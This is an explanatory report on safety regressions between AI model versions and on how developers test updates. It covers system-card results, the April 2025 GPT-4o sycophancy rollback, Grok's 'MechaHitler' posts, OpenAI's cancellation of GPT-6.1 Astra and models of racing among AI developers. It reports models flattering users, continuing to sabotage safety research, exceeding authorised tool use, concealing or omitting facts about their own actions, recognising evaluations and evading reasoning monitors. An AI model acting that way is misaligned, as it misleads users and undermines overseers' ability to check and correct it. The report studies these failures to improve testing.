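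Nakao and Takemoto found some of this unevenness themselves. Violations fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT, but less steadily for Gemini and Qwen. GPT's decline also depends on its starting point, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, violated a principle in 93.3% of cases, and almost any later GPT model would look like an improvement.

The tests also measure different behaviour, which helps explain why GPT improved on the robot test and got worse on ODCV-Bench. The instructions in the robot test are openly harmful, and the safe response is usually to refuse. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a legitimate job and a reason to cheat. A developer could train a model to refuse harmful orders more reliably without making it more honest about a missed target.

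The robot study covers only one setting and relies on a single AI judge, whose verdicts the researchers spot-checked on 45 responses. They also switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models, although many people use it. The study is still good evidence that models have generally become better at refusing openly harmful instructions, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests on any particular update.

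### Regressions that developers reported

Developers run their own comparisons before a release, and some publish results that make the new model look worse. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products with the same weights. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* identified safety regressions in three areas: self-harm conversations, resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), and willingness to compromise AI safety research. The researchers thought Anthropic had reported these without drawing attention to them, under a reassuring headline.

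Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products supports much of this, but the results depend heavily on which older model is the baseline. Opus 4.8 was an earlier model for general use, while Mythos Preview, the direct predecessor of Mythos 5, was more restricted.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 70% | 61% | 54% |
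| Malicious coding requests refused | 95.4% | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| Malicious computer-use tasks refused | 93.8% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| Browser attacks that succeeded, without safeguards | 5.9% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| Browser attacks that succeeded, with existing safeguards | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Sabotage of safety research continued | 2% | 1% | 14% |

The 16-point difference in the self-harm results could be chance. The margins of error are 14 points for Mythos 5 and 13 for Mythos Preview, and if these are 95% margins, the difference has a margin of about 19 points. But Anthropic's experts read the conversations and judged the new model slightly weaker overall. The new model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, a practice that clinicians dispute.

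Anthropic responded by changing the system prompt in its Claude app. With that prompt, Fable 5 handled 96% of the self-harm conversations appropriately, against 85% for Opus 4.8. Without it, Fable 5 scored 58%, and companies that build on the API get this weaker behaviour unless they add a similar prompt. So the release was probably an improvement for people using Anthropic's app and possibly worse for users of other companies' products.

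Mythos 5's prompt-injection results depended heavily on the test. On a fixed collection of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, it had the best result Anthropic had seen. In Anthropic's browser tests, which used newer attacks by professional red-teamers, it did far worse than Mythos Preview. With the safeguards then in use, it also did worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have missed this problem if it had reused Mythos Preview's results. Anthropic then built stronger safeguards that stopped every attack in all 129 test environments, and planned to deploy them.

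Simula gave too little context for the last row of the table. It wrote that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions, which matches the row's 14% and 2%. But the UK AI Security Institute got these figures by writing the start of a transcript in which the model was already sabotaging the research, then having the model continue. Without such an opening, Mythos 5 did not sabotage anything in the institute's tests. The institute called the increase noteworthy because a model that starts behaving badly in real use might continue, but it was unsure what the result meant for real deployments. The institute also tested a checkpoint from before the release, so the final model may behave somewhat differently.

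Simula's complaint about presentation is partly fair. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic mentions "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm but omits the sabotage result and the fall in refusals of malicious coding requests. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. This accurately described the results of its broad audit, but the audit averages results over about 2,900 investigations, and such an average can stay level while one specific behaviour gets much worse.

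Later Anthropic releases also had mixed results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled long conversations about as well as Opus 4.8 and did better on elections, but gave too much detail in some answers about reducing the harm from risky behaviour. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported less misaligned behaviour than in Mythos 5 and fewer false claims of having finished a task. The new model was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

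Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide. In its cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on some tests. These admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. But readers can't tell from them how common regressions are, because each company chooses its own tests and how much to publish.

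### Why training can weaken behaviour it was not aimed at

A language model's safety behavior depends on the same weights as its other abilities. The weights that help it write code, for example, also affect whether it refuses to write malware. During further training, a program adjusts the weights to improve the model's score on a chosen set of examples. If those examples contain no conversations about self-harm, the score doesn't measure how the model handles them, so training can change that behavior unchecked. In the severe form of this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, a network learns a new task and loses its ability at an old one.

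Evidence that this affects the safety of chatbots goes back to 2023, when researchers from Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had become less likely to answer sensitive questions, and GPT-3.5 more likely. Other researchers showed that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples, could quickly remove a model's safeguards. This could happen even when the person doing the training meant no harm, as Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Provably Safe Model Updates*.

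More recent results suggest that it is hard to predict whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models that developers had fine-tuned for medicine with the general models they came from. Only seven of the medical models broke fewer ethical principles on the robot test, so medical training evidently did not reliably teach medical ethics. Among Google's MedGemma models, the small one was less safe than its general counterpart and the large one was safer.

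Sometimes developers aim at a behaviour and get more of it than they wanted. In Anthropic's coding tests, Mythos 5 completed 99.6% of legitimate security requests, up from 94.8% for Opus 4.8, but its refusals of malicious ones fell by five percentage points. Training a model to be more willing to do security work in general would produce this pattern, although the scores alone don't show the cause. Nakao and Takemoto found a similar trade-off across seven Claude models. Those that obeyed fewer harmful instructions also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of −0.893. The training signals can also cause problems, as when OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o partly for answers that users liked.

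Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have tried to prevent such side effects mathematically. The developer chooses a measure of some unwanted behaviour, such as the error rate on an earlier task, and sets the highest acceptable average for it. The developer then looks for a region around the model's current weights in which every setting of the weights keeps the average at or below that limit. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the developer moves them back to the nearest point inside it. Any update that keeps the weights inside the region therefore meets the limit, whatever data the developer trained on. To protect against several unwanted behaviours at once, the developer keeps the weights where all the regions overlap.

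Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that full re-evaluation is often impractical because of cost, delay or missing data. Guaranteeing a test result across a whole region of possible updates would remove the need to repeat the test after each one. Finding the largest such region exactly is not feasible, so they use simpler shapes that are easier to check. Their experiments cover tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying hate speech, which are far simpler than those a general chatbot handles. The guarantee also applies only to behaviour that somebody has defined and measured, so it would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery.

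### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even when a developer runs the same test on both versions, the test may be too small to reveal a problem. Suppose a new version gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the developer tests it with 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. Each prompt has a 0.9999 chance of producing no failure. The chance that all 3,000 produce none is

0.9999^3000 ≈ e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74.

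So the developer would miss the problem about 74% of the time. It would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 such failures daily.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of safety. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in any of the 40 ODCV-Bench scenarios, but Li and colleagues calculated that its true failure rate on scenarios of this kind could be as high as 8.8%. At that rate, the chance of 40 clean results would be only 2.5% ((1 − 0.088)^40 ≈ 0.025).

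Detecting a change in a failure rate takes even more data than detecting a failure. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of prompts and the new one on 3%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If it tests each version on its own random sample, the standard formula for the number of prompts per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

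The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The steps are:

1. (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
2. 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487
3. (0.03 − 0.02)² = 0.0001
4. n = 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The developer therefore needs about 3,800 prompts per version for each type of harm it wants to track separately. By the same formula, a test with 80 runs per version, the size of ODCV-Bench, can reliably detect a rise from a starting rate of 25% only if the rise is at least about 20 percentage points. This helps explain why most of the changes Li and colleagues measured were too small to distinguish from random variation.

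Developers need fewer prompts if they give both versions the same ones, as OpenAI does in its McNemar test for disallowed content. The reduction is largest when the new version fails on every prompt that the old one failed, plus another 1% of all prompts. Six new failures and no improvements would then be statistically significant (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03), and about 800 prompts give an 80% chance of finding at least six. In practice developers need more prompts than this, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary and the new version will usually fix some old failures while adding new ones.

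Deliberate attacks can reveal weaknesses with fewer prompts because they concentrate on situations where failure is likely. Mitra's search program raised Gemma 3's share of harmful answers from 11.3% with the plain requests to 33.7%. But the result can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the problem. To learn both whether an update opened a new weakness and how many people it will affect, a developer needs to test the old and new versions with both deliberate attacks and a large random sample.

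## Case reports: two harmful updates and one cancelled release

Safety scores can show that a new version behaves worse than its predecessor, but not how the fault got past the company's checks or how it affected users. OpenAI and xAI each published an account of an update that went wrong in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI found a safety regression in an unreleased model and cancelled its release. Cases like these become public because a company visibly makes a mistake or reverses a decision, so they can't show how often updates cause harm.

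### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with an updated version. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The BBC reported an exchange in which the model told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them.

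The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations). OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

OpenAI gave the most detail about its use of user feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the data is useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

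A small example with invented numbers shows how two individually harmless changes can do this. Suppose one signal measures quality and gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6. Another measures user approval and gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Two teams then each propose moving 0.1 of the weight from quality to approval. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though each team would have tested its own change and found nothing wrong.

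*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) suggests why the new thumbs-up signal was risky. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, while a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these ratings, and that GPT-4o could score well on it too easily. ChatGPT users always rate answers to their own prompts. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer.

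### What OpenAI tested and why it launched

OpenAI checked the update with offline evaluations on stored questions, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test. Lambert estimates that a process like this produces hundreds of separate signals. The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not listed sycophancy among the things to look for, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company also had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance,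 but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI had tested this version, but none of the formal tests measured the fault. It had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well. OpenAI has since called that decision "the wrong call".

Lambert finds the decision mistaken but understandable, because AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores. He adds that many models feel odd in some way. OpenAI has reported the one occasion when its testers' unease was justified, but nobody outside the company knows how often they felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If that happened with every second update, the warning was less informative than it looks in hindsight.

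A larger A/B test would probably have made the launch look safer. Suppose 52% of users prefer the flattering version. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the company can't be sure that users have any preference. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about 1 point, so the company can be fairly confident that users prefer the flattering version. A short test of how the model responds to bad ideas would have been more useful than extra ratings. For instance, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and counted how often each one praised them.

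Even a dedicated test might have missed part of the problem. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that features like memory are extremely hard to test because OpenAI would have to invent users with realistic histories and could never cover every kind of person.

### The rollback

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
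|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored feedback and internal signals; changed the system prompt late on Sunday night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do so within hours, and the new prompt reduced much of the harm. Replacing the model took longer, even though the previous version was ready, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

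About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many received harmful advice during those days, so the evidence of harm consists of individual exchanges and the company's description. A rollback can't undo decisions that people made because of encouraging responses from the model.

Some respected members of the AI community thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep people using it, and had backed down only because of the reaction. Lambert rejects this, saying that people who train model behaviour at several companies told him they were not thinking about user retention. Their word is weak evidence, but a training error explains why OpenAI's own testers were uneasy about the result.

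### OpenAI's promised reforms

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence came from proxy measurements or testers' impressions. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version first in an "alpha" phase. It admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would announce such updates in future and explain their known limitations.

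The system card for GPT-5, released that August, is good evidence that OpenAI introduced the tests. It reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main chat model, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. Later cards are less clear. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception, hallucination and conversations about mental health, but none of the headings on model behaviour mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may still run such a test, or include it under another heading. Whatever tests it ran, OpenAI still had to make GPT-6 less flattering for people on some ChatGPT plans in October 2026.

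The promise to communicate better has had mixed results. For example, OpenAI announced the May 2026 change to GPT-5.5 Instant, but weeks later had not added it to the system card. The best evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise about deception is that it cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deceptive behaviour.

One of the first remedies OpenAI announced may not go far enough. The company said it would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead of immediate reactions. That should help where people enjoy flattery at first and later regret taking the chatbot's advice. But some people may stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that tells them they are right, and the new approach would then still reward flattery.

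### Learning from real use

OpenAI's broader lesson from the episode was that its evaluations "won't catch everything". It says it tests extensively before launch for severe risks it already knows about. For subtler problems, such as a change in tone, it argues that real use helps it find out what matters to people.

The April update partly supports the view that public use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's checks missed the fault, and the company recognised it within two days of completing the rollout. Hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot in ways that no test designer would think of. For example, OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier.

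But the A/B test also consisted of real use, and its results misled OpenAI. In that test the company looked at totals, such as ratings and preferences, while after the launch people could describe what was wrong with the answers. Written comments from a few thousand volunteers might well have given OpenAI the same warning. The alpha phase follows this reasoning and exposes far fewer people than a full release.

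Real use also reveals some faults much better than others. Users easily notice and share an absurd compliment, but if the model gently confirms a user's mistaken belief, the user may be pleased and not complain. If the April version had flattered people a little less, OpenAI might have taken months to notice the problem instead of days.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o's first launch

A separate dispute concerns GPT-4o's original release on 13 May 2024, almost a year before the sycophantic update. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company moved the release forward to launch before a Google event on 14 May, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. The plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits, filed in California that November, make a similar allegation.

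The allegation has some independent support. In July 2024, long before the lawsuits, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had felt pressure to finish testing for catastrophic risks in one week, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew the results. Its sources were unnamed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

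OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published 87 days after the launch, reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers examined the model between early March and late June 2024. The one-week figure may therefore be accurate for the dangerous-capability tests but not for safety testing as a whole. Some of the red teaming took place after the launch, partly because OpenAI released the model's voice features later.

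The lawsuits also allege that GPT-4o's design contributed to several deaths. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death when it answered his parents' complaint in November 2025. By then, no court had decided whether OpenAI rushed the testing or whether that contributed to the deaths. On the day the parents sued, the company acknowledged in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade.

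Because of that weakness, what the tests cover matters more than how long testing lasts. A tester who asks one question about self-harm and checks the answer will not discover what the model does after hundreds of messages. Another month of such questions would also have missed the problem, but a few very long test conversations might have found it.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, so the update that OpenAI released and withdrew later that month can't have played a part. But GPT-4o had already changed since OpenAI tested it in May 2024, because the company had altered its personality and helpfulness in several major updates. If the court wants to know what OpenAI's tests had shown about the version he was using, it will need the results for those updates as well as for the launch.

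### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X, which replies to people who mention it, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". X deleted many of the posts, and xAI temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. The posts came from the model already in service. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, a day later, without a system card.

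xAI apologised on 12 July and published an explanation on X. Late in the evening of 7 July, Pacific time, it had updated some code that prepares material for the model before it writes a reply. The update unintentionally added a set of old instructions to those that Grok already received. They stayed in effect for about 16 hours. xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

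The company removed the instructions in turn, watched how the replies changed, and identified three that were responsible. These were to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, when a thread already contained hate speech, Grok tended to continue in the same spirit instead of refusing.

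xAI deleted the instructions and then tested the whole system, including on simulated copies of the threads that had produced the worst replies. It also added monitoring and new checks before release. Its explanation mentions no test of the changed system before 7 July, so this is probably a case of an untested change, like OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time.

The explanation is detailed and plausible, but only xAI could run the experiments behind it. The Verge had reported another possible cause. A few days before the posts, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line on 8 July. Outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions contributed. The claim that the model was not at fault is only partly convincing, because an instruction to match the tone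 of a conversation should not be enough to make a chatbot praise Hitler. A model with stronger safety training might have refused to do so under the same instructions.

A test of the whole system would have had a good chance of catching the fault. More testing of the model alone would not have helped, since its weights did not change. xAI could have kept a few hundred hostile threads and checked Grok's replies to them after every code change, much as it did after the incident. Such a test takes minutes, and a simple classifier could have detected failures this extreme.

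In May 2025, Grok had already brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop staff from changing them without a review. Less than eight weeks later, a code change introduced the faulty instructions. A review of prompt edits can easily miss such a change, so a company also has to check the complete text that the model receives.

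Problems continued after xAI removed the instructions. On 15 July the company said that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and sometimes gave a related answer. xAI changed Grok 4's instructions to prevent this. Online jokes about one system's fault had affected its successor, and tests run before 8 July could not have covered this effect.

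### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to improve on GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for 25 days when OpenAI confirmed the decision.

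Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal's report, writes that the model tried to hide the truth about actions it had or had not taken, and that it used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission.

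These faults are worse in combination. A user can often reverse the damage when an agent admits that it exceeded its instructions, but may not know there is any damage if the agent conceals what it did. The risk also grows as people supervise agents less, and OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help.

OpenAI has published more about how it tested the predecessor. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September, describes a new test OpenAI built to check whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The system card also covers whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about coding work, and what it does when its search tool is broken. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo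 Research ran further alignment tests.

Jain's description suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on tests of this kind, but the coverage gives no scores, so the rate of exceeding authorisation could have risen from 0% to 2% or to 40%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two problems. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish the missing information, because OpenAI never released the model.

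The case is still strong evidence for testing each version. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the new test of scope, and GPT-6.1 Astra's name made it look like a modest update. If OpenAI had treated the older model's results as a proxy for the newer one's, as it has done for its Pro models, it would have had no reason to stop the release. OpenAI caught the problem because it had tests for these two behaviours and ran them again.

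The decision also had downsides, which makes it a more credible sign that the tests can block a launch. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company was expected to make several announcements. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, so people who wanted a better Astra model waited between 17 and 47 days longer, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the cancelled model. That is a short delay, and a company further behind its competitors might have found it harder to accept.

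Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Barez also called for independent oversight. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so if it had released the model, outsiders might never have learned that the decision was close.

### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6.2 Astra

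OpenAI went ahead with the rest of the 6.1 series, releasing GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it confirmed the cancellation and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. The headings in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, show that OpenAI repeated several tests on that model, including those on respecting warnings and deceiving users.

OpenAI also used outside testers for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its work on biological misuse, and developers rarely publish such dates. SecureBio got access on 26 October, 22 days before the release. It delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November.

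SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI's safety classifiers were switched off. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the regression, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so those safeguards would probably have protected the public anyway. But if someone had found a way around the classifiers, the early variant would have refused few of these requests.

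OpenAI received the finding, corrected the model and had the correction checked in less than three weeks. So a useful outside test can fit into a fast release schedule, at least when the testers already have their questions and a comparison with an earlier model. Barez's warning about GPT-6.1 Astra applies to this correction too. He said that training a model to do better on the test where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause, and that developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere.

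The results on honesty were less reassuring. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the main findings from the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and changed when they refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz says only partly solved the problem.

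Leaving out a known obstacle resembles one of the faults that led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was also worse than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. The new fault may be much milder, since a report that omits a failed test is less misleading than one that claims the test passed. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra because it was clearly better than the cancelled model or because the company accepted more risk.

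The tests may also have become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean "we are losing ground". The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. But if a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, and repeating the test on the next version will not reveal the gap.

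A release check also comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased OpenAI models. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. After the September cancellation, Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users. To achieve that, it has to test a new version before its own staff and systems start to rely on it.

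## Whether competition shortens testing: models, testimony and company conduct

A developer that spends another month testing a model gives its rivals more time to release theirs first. Researchers have modelled this pressure since at least 2013, and people who test models have complained about it. But in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, days after Anthropic, its closest rival, said it did not need to pause.

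### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

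Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That team has two options:

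- It can undercut the leader and win, which is worth about s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s.

The other team benefits from undercutting the leader if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, because at any higher level the other team would cut its own precautions and overtake.

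With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The other team's payoff is 0.2 whether or not it undercuts that safety level. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the other team would get almost 0.4 by undercutting and only 0.3 by losing. If enmity is 1 and the lead is unchanged, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

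More competitors make this race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The risk is lower, at 50% and 80%, if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release models, so they are probably closer to the more dangerous case, in which teams know each other's capabilities.

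### Repeated releases and later models

Armstrong and colleagues designed their model for a single race that ends when somebody wins. A company that releases a chatbot a month late may lose some customers, but it can compete again with the next version. Only the winner's safety matters in the model, whereas any company with a popular product can harm its users.

The model's penalty for a disaster also fits product releases badly, because it falls equally on every team. A harmful update usually hurts its own developer the most, through lawsuits or lost customers, and may even help competitors.

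The teams also know exactly how safe they are, while real developers test partly to find out. Competition probably pushes developers mainly to shorten or skip slow work, such as expert red teaming, because skipping automated tests saves little time.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a model closer to repeated releases. Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them. They split a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed.

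Say the market is worth 10 per round, precautions cost 1, and a developer without them works 1.5 times as fast. The earnings per round are then:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 4 | 3 |
| Developer ignores them | 6 | 5 |

Ignoring precautions earns a developer 2 more per round, whatever its rival does, but these figures leave out accidents. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a similar race in which the developer that ignores precautions bears the risk itself. If that risk is added to the figures above, ignoring precautions stops being profitable once expected losses from accidents exceed 2 per round, for example a 1% chance of losing more than 200. Large enough penalties from courts or customers could therefore make careful testing profitable even under strong competition.

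Whether competitors race can also depend on the level of danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Self-interest can lead them to pause, because the risk can outweigh the benefit of winning.

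These models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because a firm is less willing to slow down if it can't see whether its rival has done so. Secrecy may therefore reduce the temptation to cut corners in a single race but make cooperation harder in a long one.

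### Reports of days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for risks such as help with biological weapons.

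Another concern was that OpenAI had tested earlier, weaker versions of its models than the ones it released. Longer testing would not fix this, because tests of an earlier version can miss abilities that the model gained later.

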